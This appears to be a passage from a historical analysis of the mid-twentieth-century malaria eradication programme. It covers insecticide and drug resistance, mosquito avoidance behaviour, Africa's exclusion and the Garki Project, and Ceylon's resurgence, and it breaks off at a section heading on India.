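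India's first resistant malaria mosquito was *Anopheles stephensi*, which breeds in wells and cisterns in cities. *Anopheles culicifacies*, the main carrier in the countryside, was also resistant by the end of the 1950s, when India was just starting its national eradication programme. In Central America the important species was *Anopheles albimanus*, and Nicaragua's programme already faced resistance to both DDT and dieldrin in 1960. Sri Lanka's health service did not detect possible DDT resistance until 1969, in *culicifacies* and *Anopheles subpictus*. By 1974 it had found resistance in every malaria-carrying species.

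More than fifty *Anopheles* species have shown some DDT resistance since 1946. That total includes any species with at least one resistant population, even if the species remains susceptible across most of its range.

### The part that farms played

Farm spraying and house spraying select for resistance in different groups of mosquitoes. House spraying reaches adult females that come indoors but misses the males and any females that stay outside. Insecticide that drifts or washes off fields into ditches and paddies reaches larvae of both sexes, including the offspring of mosquitoes that never enter houses. Where mosquitoes breed among crops, farm spraying can therefore expose more of the mosquito population than house spraying does.

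El Salvador, which exported a great deal of cotton, is the usual example. In *Malaria Elimination in El Salvador*, Schneider, Romero Chévez and colleagues (2016) attribute its mosquitoes' resistance to DDT partly to overuse of the insecticide on cotton. The ministry's substitute, propoxur, also lost effectiveness. Guatemala and Honduras, which had the same mosquitoes and also grew cotton, had similar waves of malaria until the early 1980s.

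Resistance could also develop without farm spraying, however. The Nigerian mosquitoes became resistant within about a year and a half in a district where farms had not used insecticides, so house spraying must have been enough on its own. In most other places both kinds of spraying went on at once and nobody measured their effects separately, so it is uncertain how much agriculture contributed. It seems safe to say that farm spraying made resistance come sooner in the cotton districts, but it is much less clear that a ban on farm use would have kept DDT effective for the programme.

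### Mosquitoes that avoided the walls

A mosquito can also escape DDT without any chemical defence, by leaving the wall before it absorbs a lethal dose or by never resting there. Many *Anopheles* find DDT irritating. The first study of this irritation, on *quadrimaculatus*, found that females became restless soon after touching a treated surface and left the house before feeding. Later observers found that many of the mosquitoes that left had already picked up a lethal dose and died within a day. *Review of insecticide resistance and behavioral avoidance of vectors of human diseases* points out that none of these early studies compared treated houses with untreated ones, so they could not show how many of the mosquitoes left because of DDT.

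Evidence from southern Mexico forced the programme to take mosquitoes' avoidance of insecticide seriously. From May to August 1962, De Zulueta and Garrett-Jones worked with Mexican staff on the coast of Oaxaca, where malaria persisted despite thorough spraying (*An Investigation of the Persistence of Malaria Transmission in Mexico*). Martinez-Palacios and Zulueta (1964) reported in *Ethological Changes in Anopheles pseudopunctipennis in Mexico After Prolonged Use of DDT* that the behaviour of this species, one of those found on the Oaxaca coast, had changed. According to Nájera and colleagues, the programme recognised that it had "problem areas" only in the mid-1960s, after this evidence from Mexico.

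What had changed is harder to establish. Spraying might favour mosquitoes with an inherited tendency to rest outdoors, in which case that tendency would spread as other inherited resistance does. It might also kill the mosquitoes that rest indoors and leave the outdoor ones for collectors to catch, or irritate mosquitoes into leaving when they would otherwise have stayed inside. All three would produce similar counts of mosquitoes on walls. The review of avoidance argues that nobody has adequately documented the inherited kind in nature, so it prefers "behavioural avoidance" to the older term "behavioural resistance".

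Avoidance can also protect people. Fernández Salas and Roberts, in *Host selection patterns of anopheles pseudopunctipennis under insecticide spraying situations*, found that far fewer mosquitoes in southern Mexico contained human blood after house spraying, which they attributed to DDT's irritant effect. Macdonald's formula squares the human biting rate *a*, so a repellent that halves it cuts vectorial capacity fourfold without killing any mosquitoes, but there is no such benefit if mosquitoes bite before they leave. Repelling mosquitoes is still a weak substitute for killing them, because it would have to prevent about 85% of bites on people to match a 42-fold reduction from spraying.

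Mosquitoes that never touch a wall limit how much spraying can reduce transmission. If they accounted for a tenth of transmission, even an insecticide that stopped all the rest would cut the total only tenfold. More generally, if a share *u* of transmission is out of reach, spraying can reduce transmission by at most a factor of 1/*u*.

| Share of transmission out of reach | Greatest possible reduction | Reduction if spraying cuts the rest 42-fold |
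|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 30-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 14-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 8-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 2-fold |

Because spraying misses a tenth of the mosquitoes, it cannot end malaria on its own where each case causes more than ten others before spraying begins. The limit falls to five if the programme aims for the practical target of 0.5 new cases per case. Making the insecticide ten times as effective against the mosquitoes it reaches would improve the overall reduction in transmission only from about eightfold to just under tenfold. To go further, a programme would need to attack the outdoor mosquitoes another way, for instance by killing their larvae, or clear the parasites from people with drugs.

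The ceiling assumes that the same mosquitoes always rest outdoors. If instead every mosquito rests outdoors one time in ten, at random, nearly all of them will eventually land on a sprayed wall. Suppose that landing there is always fatal and that a mosquito rests four times while the parasite matures. One in ten mosquitoes would survive if the habit were fixed, but only one in ten thousand if it were random. Malariologists therefore needed to know how individual mosquitoes behaved over time, which they could not learn by counting how many were resting indoors on a given morning.

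### Chloroquine and the medicated salt

Selection worked on parasites as it did on mosquitoes. A sick person can carry billions of parasites. Chloroquine kills the sensitive ones, but if a few can expel the drug from the compartment where it acts, they keep multiplying and supply most of the parasites that the next mosquito picks up. The drug also stays in the body for weeks at a falling concentration, so parasites from a new bite may meet a dose that kills only the most sensitive of them.

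Doctors in Venezuela and Thailand reported in the late 1950s that chloroquine was failing to cure some patients, and researchers confirmed resistance in *Plasmodium falciparum* in 1960. Nájera and colleagues write that the programme underestimated the importance of this because it still expected to stop transmission by spraying. At first it had considered drugs redundant even as a supplement. This was defensible for the attack phase, which relied on killing mosquitoes, but made little sense for consolidation, when surveillance agents relied on chloroquine to cure each remaining carrier. Resistance spread from Southeast Asia and South America over the next two decades, reaching East Africa in the late 1970s.

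Some malariologists have blamed chloroquine-treated salt for part of this. In the 1950s the Brazilian health official Mário Pinotti promoted adding the drug to table salt to protect people in the Amazon whom spray teams could not easily reach. Guyana, Cambodia and several other places ran similar projects around 1960. Critics suspect the salt because people eat very different amounts of it, and small children eat little, so a whole population could carry low, uneven levels of the drug for months. Resistance also later became entrenched in some of the areas that had used the salt, including the Amazon and the border between Cambodia and Thailand.

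The timing suggests that medicated salt was not the original cause of resistance in Asia, since treatment was already failing in Thai patients before Cambodia's project began. It does not rule out the Brazilian salt, which came earlier. Ordinary tablets could also have caused resistance, because people who stop a course once the fever has gone also take too little of the drug. Later genetic work points to a few origins, with most resistant parasites in Africa descending from an Asian lineage. There would probably be more origins if low doses in salt had readily produced resistance. The salt may well have sped up the spread of resistant parasites where they already existed. Settling the matter would have required comparing similar districts with and without medicated salt, starting before resistance appeared.

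### How much of the failure was due to resistance

El Salvador is the strongest case for blaming resistance, because its programme failed while increasing its efforts rather than cutting back. Reported malaria rose from 10,066 cases in 1960 to 82,960 in 1967. In 1968 the government began a three-year plan of DDT spraying, house-to-house case-finding and mass drug treatment in every malarious area, but it could not regain control. Schneider and colleagues also mention unstable funding and the rising cost of insecticide, so resistance was not the only problem even there.

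Elsewhere, spraying still worked despite resistance. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, report that DDT resistance was widespread in India when malaria returned there, but DDT remained partly effective and other insecticides worked. For Turkey, where resistance was high, they cite an account that attributes malaria's return to administrative and financial failings. Indonesia had resistance to both insecticides and drugs, but still greatly reduced malaria once it intensified its efforts.

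Macdonald's arithmetic helps explain why the results differed so much. If partial resistance raises mosquitoes' daily survival under spraying from 0.7 to 0.8, spraying reduces vectorial capacity only about sevenfold instead of 42-fold. A sevenfold reduction is still enough to end transmission in a district where each case initially causes three others, but not in one where each causes twenty. A 42-fold reduction would have been enough in both.

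Cohen and colleagues also provide the main statistical argument for ranking resistance low. They searched the literature for resurgences and recorded the causes that other writers had proposed for each. Of 75 resurgences, those writers linked 68 at least partly to weakened malaria programmes and 24 to technical problems such as resistance. They cited insecticide resistance in 14 cases and drug resistance in 15. Baird (2019), in *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history*, uses these figures to make a similar point about the end of the eradication programme. But the resurgences run from the 1930s to the 2000s, and many began after the programme ended.

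Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their review's evidence is thin. Only 45 of the 273 proposed causes came with detailed analysis. Weakened programmes accounted for 27 of those 45 and technical problems for three, which is consistent with the review's overall finding, but the sample is small. Few of the original writers had tested mosquitoes thoroughly during the resurgence, so they may have missed cases where resistance contributed.

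A more serious problem is that the review covers only resurgences, and malaria has to fall before it can resurge. It leaves out places where resistance or avoidance kept spraying from succeeding, such as coastal Oaxaca in 1962. El Salvador's steep rise in the 1960s is also missing from the review's list of 75. The review is therefore good evidence about why gains were lost, but much weaker evidence about why some areas never made any.

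Resistance could itself weaken a programme's operations, so the two causes of failure overlap. DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, so resistance to it made programmes more expensive to continue. Nicaragua's programme failed after 1960 because of both resistance and lack of money, and a richer country with the same mosquitoes could have bought another insecticide. Resistance could also reduce public support. In French Guiana, householders reportedly lost faith in spraying because it no longer killed their cockroaches. A historian could fairly attribute either case to resistance or to weak operations.

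In Sri Lanka, the opposite error is to blame DDT resistance too much for the malaria epidemic of 1967–1968. The country had stopped routine spraying in 1964, so mosquitoes could survive on unsprayed walls without being resistant. Even so, *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria* records a belief that resistance contributed greatly to the epidemic. Resistance may have made the epidemic harder to control afterwards, and in 1975 the government replaced DDT with malathion.

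On balance, the reviewers are right that operational failure was the main cause in most of the countries that lost their gains. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* is also right to warn against neglecting resistance when explaining the programme's breakdown, because resistance did real damage in parts of Central America and the Middle East. It also undermined the timetable, because it appeared within about two years in Lebanon and northern Nigeria, before an attack phase could have ended.

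Mosquitoes' avoidance of insecticide probably deserves more weight than it usually gets. A ministry with enough money could respond to DDT resistance by buying another insecticide, at least for some years. But switching insecticides didn't help against mosquitoes that rested outdoors, and the programme had abandoned most of the methods that might have reached them.

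## Why was most of tropical Africa left out?

Outdoor-resting mosquitoes do the most harm to a spraying campaign where malaria spreads fastest, as it did in tropical Africa. The main carriers there, *Anopheles gambiae* and its close relatives, strongly prefer human blood and often live long enough for the parasite to mature inside them. In *African Studies Keyword*, a history of malaria campaigns in Africa, Graboyes and Alidina (2021) add that the middle of the continent has two rainy seasons a year and high humidity, which keep malaria spreading all year in many areas.

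The preference for human blood matters so much because Macdonald's formula squares the human biting rate. Suppose two species are alike except that one takes nine in ten of its meals from people and the other takes one in ten, feeding mostly on cattle. The first has 81 times the vectorial capacity.

Long infections raise the reproduction number further. *Receptivity to malaria*, a review of ways to measure transmission, notes that when people go untreated, many secondary cases arise 100 to 200 days after the first case. If mosquitoes pass on five infections a day from one person for 200 days, that person causes 1,000 new cases.

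Such numbers do occur. *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria* (Smith, McKenzie and colleagues, 2007) estimated reproduction numbers from around one to more than 3,000 across 121 African populations. The table applies the 42-fold reduction from the earlier spraying example and, separately, the roughly eightfold reduction that remains if a tenth of the mosquitoes always rest outdoors.

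| Cases caused by each case before spraying | After a 42-fold reduction | If a tenth of mosquitoes rest outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 24 | about 120 |
| 3,000 | 71 | about 370 |

Where each malaria case in Africa caused five others, spraying could end the disease, as it had in Greece. Where each case caused 1,000 others, excellent spraying would still leave each causing 24, or about seven on the more generous assumption that spraying also reduces the number of mosquitoes, cutting transmission 140-fold in all. Spraying could therefore have ended malaria in some African districts but would have fallen far short in others.

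### Kampala and the dispute over immunity

Before DDT, several leading malariologists thought it dangerous to interfere with intense malaria at all. In 1934 the British malariologist James suggested leaving African children's first attack untreated so that they could develop some immunity. The Dutch malariologist Swellengrebel argued that protection would make the disease more severe and more often fatal in older children and adults. T. Lepes, a director of WHO's malaria work, recalls both views in his foreword to *The Garki Project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980).

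The Kampala conference of 1950 overruled them and called for control "without awaiting the outcome of further experiments". But it attached a condition, which Litsios (2015) quotes in *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa*. The more intense the malaria, the more important it was to set up an organisation that could keep working until it could relax without risking an outbreak. This answered the critics' best argument in principle, that a campaign might stop halfway, but it depended on money that nobody had promised.

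Neither side had good measurements of how many young children protection would save, or how many older people would fall ill if it lapsed.

### What the pilot projects found

More than twenty pilot projects followed in the 1950s and early 1960s. According to Molineaux and Gramiccia, malaria disappeared from the islands of Mauritius and Réunion under the standard eradication methods. On the mainland, spraying worked well in tropical forest and in highland areas with seasonal malaria, but badly in the lowland savanna.

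Around Bobo-Dioulasso, in what is now Burkina Faso, teams sprayed DDT and dieldrin from 1953 to 1958, and infection rates stayed much the same in sprayed and unsprayed areas. In western Sokoto, in northern Nigeria, DDT spraying from 1957 to 1964 seemed to stop transmission for most of the year, but it resumed at the height of the rains. By 1964 infection rates had levelled off at about a sixth of the original rate in infants, a third in children aged one to four and a half in older children. This was a real gain for small children, but eradication required reducing infections to zero.

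The Pare–Taveta scheme, in villages on the border between Kenya and what is now Tanzania, came closer. Teams sprayed houses repeatedly over three and a half years between 1955 and 1959. *Malaria in school-age children in Africa* reports that the share of children with parasites in their blood fell from 73% to 7% at ages five to nine, and from 62% to 4% at ages ten to fourteen. Natural variation between years might explain a little of this, but it could hardly explain a tenfold fall.

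Even so, transmission had probably not stopped. Under the planners' model, three and a half years without new infections would have cut the share of people infected from 73% to about 0.1%. Some of the 7% still infected may have been travellers, or children with several overlapping infections, but most had probably caught malaria during the scheme. Malaria returned within ten years of the scheme's end, according to *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication*.

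WHO learned less from the pilot projects than it might have. Lepes complains that none of them collected the figures needed to judge how intense transmission was. That seems too sweeping, since *The past, present and future use of epidemiological intelligence* describes a trial in northern Kigezi, Uganda, that surveyed people and mosquitoes for a year before spraying and then tested infants for parasites every month. But nobody had established why the results were worst in the savanna.

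### "Temporary exclusion" and pre-eradication

In January 1957 Francisco Cambournac, WHO's regional director for Africa, told the Executive Board of the "temporary exclusion" of his region from the worldwide plans. Graboyes and Alidina dispute the common claim that nobody genuinely tried to eradicate malaria in Africa. They count up to 24 official efforts in at least 21 African countries between 1959 and 1968, and think the true number was higher because WHO labelled many projects "pilots" or "schemes". According to *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication*, the programme had reached only about 3.3% of Africa's malarious area by 1964, mostly at the continent's edges. Both accounts can be right, because many countries had projects that covered few of their people.

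Where WHO did attempt eradication, it faced obstacles besides intense transmission. The writer of a private 1963 letter about Zanzibar recalled "every reason to expect a model malaria eradication program", but Graboyes and Alidina found records of staff ordering the wrong supplies, planning spraying for the wrong months and drawing poor maps. They conclude from WHO's internal papers on several countries that the worst problems were inadequate tools, limited knowledge of local conditions and a slow response to resistance.

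The exclusion conflicted with the programme's own reasoning. In 1959 Candau, the director-general, said that malaria had to be solved everywhere or the money would be wasted. The following year his assistant director-general, P. M. Kaul, told the World Health Assembly that prospects in Africa looked much more hopeful. By 1961 Kaul was saying that a country had to develop its health services before it could carry out an eradication programme. WHO called this stage "pre-eradication", which Litsios reads as an admission that eradication in Africa was not possible in the near future.

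The new condition made sense because someone had to find the last cases after the spray teams left, and most African countries had few rural clinics that could do it. But the planners had let governments elsewhere begin with a separate malaria service, while African governments now had to build general health services first, with very little money.

African delegates soon saw the consequences. Most of the region was under colonial rule in 1955 and had little influence in WHO, but 24 newly independent African countries joined between 1960 and 1965. Cameroon's delegate told the Assembly in 1962 that pre-eradication would probably last several years, and that even a country that was ready would have to wait for its neighbours. In 1964 Guinea's delegate complained of an "unequal distribution of operations" and a growing gap between regions. Soper also disliked the policy, but because he thought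 WHO had invented pre-eradication to move the cost of surveillance from the malaria budget to the general health services.

The policy also meant that the programme could no longer offer other countries an end date for the maintenance phase, because Africa had no date for starting eradication, let alone finishing it. Africa's omission is enough to explain why the programme did not eradicate malaria worldwide, but it cannot explain why malaria persisted in India or El Salvador.

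### The Garki Project

WHO and the Nigerian government ran a field study in Garki District, northern Nigeria, from September 1969 to February 1976 to learn why spraying failed in the savanna. The study began as the programme was ending, too late to guide its decisions. It tested the strategy under favourable conditions, because the researchers deliberately used better supervision and more expensive measures than any national campaign could afford.

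They spent eighteen months measuring malaria before they treated anyone. Collectors sat up all night, indoors and outdoors, catching the mosquitoes that came to bite them. At the seasonal peak in the worst places, they recorded 174 bites per person per night from *gambiae* and its sister species *arabiensis*, and 94 from *Anopheles funestus*. In the eight villages with full records, a resident could expect between 18 and 145 infective bites a year. Vectorial capacity peaked at about 2,000 times the minimum needed to sustain malaria. In most villages it dropped below that minimum for about half the year, but people carried the parasite through the dry season to the next rains.

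From April 1972 to October 1973 the team applied three treatments. All three included spraying with propoxur, which the researchers chose as probably the most effective insecticide available. Propoxur also gives off a toxic vapour, which they hoped would kill mosquitoes that did not settle on walls. Teams sprayed every two months before and during each wet season and reached 99% of huts in the study villages.

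Two groups of villages also received mass drug treatment with sulfalene and pyrimethamine. Staff went from compound to compound, called each person by name and watched them swallow the dose. One group took the drugs every ten weeks. The other took them every two weeks in the wet season and every ten weeks in the dry season, and its villages also received a little larvicide. Each round reached 85% of residents on average. The team left out infants who had never tested positive, because a new infection in one of them would show that transmission was continuing.

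To measure the results, researchers followed eight clusters of villages, each with about 1,000 people. They ranked the clusters by the number of mosquitoes and assigned each treatment to one cluster from the upper half and one from the lower. Two more clusters went untreated for comparison. In the wet season of 1971, before treatment began, about 60% of people in both the untreated and the propoxur-only clusters had falciparum parasites in their blood.

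| Treatment | Villages treated (people) | Infected, wet season 1972 | Infected, wet season 1973 | Infants newly infected between surveys, wet season 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.3% | 47.5% | 49% |
| Propoxur | 104 (32,828) | 36.8% | 35.0% | 16% |
| Propoxur, drugs every ten weeks | 54 (14,129) | 10.4% | 16.5% | 8% |
| Propoxur, drugs every two weeks in the wet season | 6 (1,810) | 2.4% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

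The last column gives the share of uninfected infants who became infected between two surveys about eleven weeks apart. None of the treatments interrupted transmission for long.

Infection fell from 60% to 35% in villages sprayed with propoxur alone, but it also fell to 47.5% in untreated villages. Allowing for that decline, Molineaux and Gramiccia estimate that propoxur cut infection by only about a quarter, although it had reduced vectorial capacity by about 90%.

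The two figures are compatible because infection depended roughly on the logarithm of vectorial capacity. Where people receive dozens of infective bites a year, removing nine in ten still leaves enough to infect most of them. The effect of spraying was clearer in the infants, because they had no old infections. Their rate of new infection fell by about two-thirds compared with untreated villages.

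To see whether better spraying could have done more, the team examined the usual explanations for poor results. Coverage was almost complete, and mosquitoes placed on the sprayed walls died. Spraying worked no better in villages far from the unsprayed zone than in those near it, so mosquitoes flying in from unsprayed areas could not have mattered much. People who travelled were no more likely to be infected than those who stayed at home, at least in the villages that received only propoxur. The remaining explanations were the very high starting level of transmission and the mosquitoes that rested outdoors.

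The outdoor resters also appear to have been the same individuals each night. Geneticists working in Garki found that resting behaviour went with particular chromosome arrangements, which a mosquito keeps for life. This is worse for spraying than if every mosquito sometimes rested indoors. The 90% reduction is close to the most that spraying could achieve if mosquitoes that always rested outdoors accounted for a tenth of transmission. The researchers could not establish whether spraying had made the outdoor habit more common.

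The drugs did far more to reduce infection, but some people took very few doses while others took nearly all of them. If each round had reached a random 85% of residents, only about one person in 300 would have missed three rounds in a row. An earlier trial at Kankiya, also in northern Nigeria, had assumed random coverage when planning its drug rounds, and it achieved less than its model predicted. Many people also seem to have caught malaria again after treatment. In the villages treated every ten weeks, two-thirds of those who tested positive had taken the previous dose.

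Three years of spraying, the usual length of an attack phase, might have helped in some places. In Ungwar Bako, a village with relatively little transmission, infection was probably still falling when spraying stopped, but in Sugungum, where transmission was more intense, it had probably settled at a new level.

Molineaux and Gramiccia advised against house spraying in the rural savanna, and against mass drug treatment there because it cost too much to continue. They were confident that their results held across the dry savanna belt and thought they probably held in the wetter savanna to its south, but they did not extend them to the whole continent. At Kisumu in Kenya, spraying with a different insecticide, fenitrothion, had a much greater effect, mainly because the local mosquitoes rested indoors more often. The Garki results therefore support the decision not to promise eradication in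 the savanna, but they are weak grounds for having delayed action against malaria in so much of the rest of Africa.

### When protection stopped

The Garki researchers knew malaria would return after their experiment and followed two of the treated clusters for two more years. By the first wet season, infection was back to the level in the untreated villages. Among people over about ten, it rose above that level for a time, so eighteen months of protection had weakened their ability to suppress the parasite.

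But fever was no more common than in the untreated villages, which suggests that people had kept most of their protection against illness. During that first season, the team had also given chloroquine to children under ten and to anyone who reported a fever, so this was a gentler test than an abrupt withdrawal would have been. The researchers declined to guess what a longer period of protection would have done.

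Despite this loss, the project clearly benefited infants. Their mortality had been very high before it began, rising and falling with the risk of catching falciparum malaria, and it dropped significantly under treatment. The disputants at Kampala lacked this evidence. It counts heavily against James's advice to leave children's first attacks untreated, although it doesn't remove the danger of stopping treatment.

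Graboyes and Alidina think specialists still underrate that danger, which includes deaths among adults who would previously have been only mildly ill. Taveta's governing council understood the risk, though its members could not have explained acquired immunity. When the council heard that the scheme there would end, it said it was "morally wrong" for the researchers to leave people to "suffer the consequences unaided".

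Scientists had discussed among themselves for years the risk that malaria might return in a worse form, but Graboyes and Alidina found no evidence that they told the communities they worked in. Even the doctors and nurses Graboyes and Alidina recently interviewed in Zanzibar had only a vague understanding of why this might happen. This silence is hard to defend, because a village told of the risk could have demanded a supply of drugs before it let the first spray team in.

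### Was a different start available?

Litsios argues in his 2015 paper that WHO could have begun in Africa with rural health services, education and self-help, since specialists had recommended all of these before the war. His best evidence is the League of Nations' 1937 conference on rural hygiene in Bandoeng, Indonesia. Its malaria committee said that a government's first duty was to make treatment readily available to the sick. It wanted villagers to take part in cheap measures against mosquitoes, and it concluded that "persistence rather than perfection in control is required". Paul Russell chaired the committee, and in 1955 he urged the World Health Assembly to vote for eradication.

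Parts of this approach already existed in Africa. The British sold quinine at cost through post offices in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, and ran a similar scheme in Nigeria. In the early 1950s WHO's African office employed a French ethnologist, Jean-Paul Lebeuf, who wrote a book on applying ethnology to health work. Litsios believes the rush to eradicate left no room for such studies.

He admits that nobody can know how well his alternative would have worked. It would have needed outside money for decades, and donors were more willing to fund a short campaign. It also had no prospect of ending transmission where each case caused hundreds of others. It was no better than spraying as a plan for eradication, but it might have helped people who were going to keep catching malaria.

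On that point the Garki researchers reached a view close to the one reached at Bandoeng. They recommended keeping chloroquine in every village at cost price and teaching people the right dose for each age. They had tried this on a small scale in 1974 and 1975, with a villager handing out the tablets after brief instruction. People took it up readily, but the team lacked the resources to measure its effect on illness and deaths. Such a scheme required no laboratory or spray teams. Chloroquine resistance did not reach East Africa until the late 1970s, so a village supply begun in the 1950s would have provided about twenty years of cheap, effective treatment.

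## Why did malaria return to places that had almost eliminated it?

Spraying came close to ending malaria in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and in most of India. Ceylon recorded 17 cases in 1963 but had more than half a million a year by 1969. India recorded about 100,000 cases in 1965 and had over six million a year by 1976. In both countries the resurgence began in the consolidation phase, when spraying stopped and health workers had to find the remaining infections through surveillance.

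### Why the last infections are hard to find

Once spraying stops, mosquitoes live as long as they did before it began, and the reproduction number climbs back towards its starting level. Surveillance then has to keep that number below one by curing people early. This is possible in principle because people with falciparum malaria take over a week to become infectious. If an agent visits every house once a month and never misses an infection, the average patient is infectious for only seven to ten days before treatment, allowing up to three days for laboratory testing. Without treatment, the patient would be infectious for about 200 days, so this surveillance cuts transmission at least 20-fold.

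Malaria can keep spreading through infections that surveillance agents never find. Suppose each untreated case causes ten others and surveillance misses a tenth of infections. Each missed person then infects ten people, one of whom, on average, will also be missed, so transmission continues however quickly agents cure the other nine.

Agents took blood only from people with a current or recent fever, so they missed immune carriers who felt well and people whose vivax parasites were dormant. The hamlets that spray teams struggled to reach were also hard for agents to reach, so spraying and blood sampling tended to miss the same people.

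Checking blood slides also became more tedious as infections became rarer. Indian laboratories examined about 270 slides for each infection they found in 1961, and about 440 in 1962. A microscopist who has seen hundreds of clean slides can easily overlook a parasite in the next one.

Indian officials knew that this phase would be difficult. S. P. Ramakrishnan, director of the Malaria Institute of India, compared some of the work to looking for a needle in a haystack, in an issue of the magazine *Swasth Hind* that opened with the health minister's *World Health Day-1960 Message* (1960). But he expected most of India to be free of malaria in 1966. He wrote that public health departments could then handle the remaining work as part of their routine duties, at negligible cost.

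### The numbers that let spraying stop

The Expert Committee's sixth report had advised programmes to search harder as cases fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague and asked for figures. According to Nájera and colleagues, the Committee supplied these in its eighth and tenth reports, as indicators of when an area could end the attack phase.

| Indicator | Threshold | In a district of one million people |
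|---|---|---|
| Annual parasite incidence (confirmed cases per 1,000 people) | Below 0.5 in the eighth report, below 0.1 in the tenth | Fewer than 500 cases, later fewer than 100 |
| Annual blood examination rate (share of people tested) | Over 10% | More than 100,000 slides |
| Slide positivity rate (share of slides with parasites) | Under 5% | Fewer than 5,000 positives per 100,000 slides |

In practice the decision depended on the first two thresholds, because the third added almost nothing. A district that examined 100,000 slides and found fewer than 500 cases had a positivity rate below 0.5%, a tenth of the permitted level.

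A district of one million people that reported 100 cases from just over 100,000 slides would easily meet the eighth report's standard, and with 99 cases it would also meet the tenth's. If the people tested were a random tenth of the population, the district would have about 1,000 infections, 900 of them undetected. The true number might be lower, because agents tested people with fevers, who were more likely than average to be infected. It could also be much higher. Suppose nearly all the slides came from villages near roads, and agents seldom visited a forest tract where 20,000 people lived. If 5% of those people carried parasites, the district would have another 1,000 carriers, but its reported figures would be the same.

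Weak surveillance also made the incidence threshold easier to meet, since an agent who skipped a village reported no cases there. The blood examination rate was meant to guard against this, but it was based on the total number of slides, regardless of where they came from.

The Committee insisted that local experience and the capacity of local services should guide the decision, but managers used the figures as pass marks for moving from one phase to the next. This was understandable, because a manager responsible for hundreds of districts needs a common rule. A better rule would have set a minimum number of slides for each village or group of villages. The numbered houses and maps from the preparation phase made this possible.

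### Ceylon, 1963 to 1969

Ceylon had several advantages against malaria. It was an island with one main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, which transmitted the parasite rather inefficiently and rested indoors after feeding. The post could carry a blood slide from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within 24 hours (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014, *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*). An epidemic in 1934–1935 had given the government and the public a strong motive to act.

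Sri Lanka's health service began spraying DDT in 1945. When it cut back in 1954 because cases were falling, malaria rose and it had to send the spraying teams out again, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*. This was an early warning of what could happen when spraying stopped.

Ceylon joined the global programme in 1958 and skipped the preparation phase because it already had the staff and facilities. The dry zone, where most malaria occurred, began with the attack phase. The wetter zones began with consolidation, without spraying, because nobody had found active transmission there. In May 1960 a survey tested a fifth of the island's infants and found no parasites, which was strong evidence that transmission had nearly stopped. Ceylon had 17 cases in 1963, 11 caught abroad and six caught locally.

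Karunaweera and colleagues write that in April 1963 Sri Lanka's government stopped spraying everywhere except in barrier zones around the jungle. New cases appeared within months, and teams resumed spraying in the affected areas. Other accounts date the end of routine spraying to 1964. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* reports that the country entered the consolidation phase that year and disbanded many of its spray teams. The two dates probably refer to different steps in ending the spraying.

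The decision to stop followed WHO's rules. Seventeen cases among nearly 11 million people is about a sixtieth of the strictest threshold. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* adds that the government wanted to avoid breeding DDT-resistant mosquitoes, a risk that had been Candau's main argument for a short campaign.

The worse mistake came afterwards, when the surveillance system, as Nájera and colleagues report, did not react to four years of clear deterioration from 1963 to 1967. Small clusters of falciparum malaria, and of a milder species, *Plasmodium malariae*, reappeared and multiplied. Then, between July and September 1967, the country reported 800 cases, most vivax. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* attributes these to a previously unknown reservoir of infected people. Most were in farming settlements and new development projects.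 The parasite reached the gem-mining centre of Elahera and the pilgrimage town of Kataragama, and people who had gathered there carried it to the rest of the malarious regions.

Even 800 cases in three months did not look alarming as a national average. Over a year, that rate would come to about 0.3 cases per 1,000 people, still below the eighth report's threshold for stopping spraying. WHO intended the thresholds for particular areas, where the clusters would have been much easier to see. But while managers could use the thresholds to decide when to stop spraying, they also needed a test for when to resume it.

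A small malaria outbreak can quickly become a large one. Growth from six local cases to half a million in six years takes about sixteen doublings, or one every four or five months. At a steady rate, the country would have had only about 1,500 cases a year after three years. The actual growth was uneven, but a few spray teams could probably have controlled the outbreak in 1965 or 1966, which the whole national service could not do in 1968.

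Ceylon also had reason to expect more epidemics. It had 20 between 1868 and 1948, according to *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*, or about one every four years. Their timing depended partly on drought, which left pools along the riverbeds where *culicifacies* could breed. Nájera and colleagues criticize the surveillance system because it did not take into account thirty years of knowledge about this cycle. The success in 1963 may have been partly due to a quiet year in the cycle.

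The epidemic reached about three-fifths of Ceylon, but only 58 people reportedly died, whereas the epidemic of 1934–1935 had killed about 80,000. Most accounts attribute the low death toll to the predominance of vivax, and chloroquine presumably helped. Critics had feared such an epidemic in 1955, but with many more deaths, and Ceylon might have fared much worse with a different parasite.

Accounts of these events give very different numbers, mainly because they count different things. *From malaria control to eradication* (2017) gives 2.8 million cases for 1946, and others give about two million a year for the late 1940s. These are estimates of everyone who fell ill. The 91,990 cases given for 1953 are probably reported cases, and the 17 for 1963 are laboratory-confirmed infections. The fall was enormous by any measure, but comparing 2.8 million with 17 exaggerates it.

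*From malaria control to eradication* also reports 18 cases for 1966. Other accounts show malaria already rising by 1965, so this is probably the 1963 low point, misdated and slightly wrong. Estimates for the whole epidemic range from about 500,000 to 1.5 million cases. The lower figure is hard to accept, because the country registered 537,700 cases in 1969 alone. Some writers date the epidemic to 1967–1968 and others to 1968–1969, because it began in late 1967 and registered cases were still very high in 1969.

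Most writers blame complacency, but Karunaweera and colleagues consider the exact cause unclear. They list migration, carriers without symptoms and changes in mosquito behaviour among the possible causes. Few records survive, and researchers have no preserved parasites or mosquitoes to examine. Still, the sequence of events points strongly to the withdrawal of spraying and the slow response. "Complacency" describes the slow response better than the withdrawal, because WHO's plan called for governments to stop spraying at about this point.

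### India and its health centres

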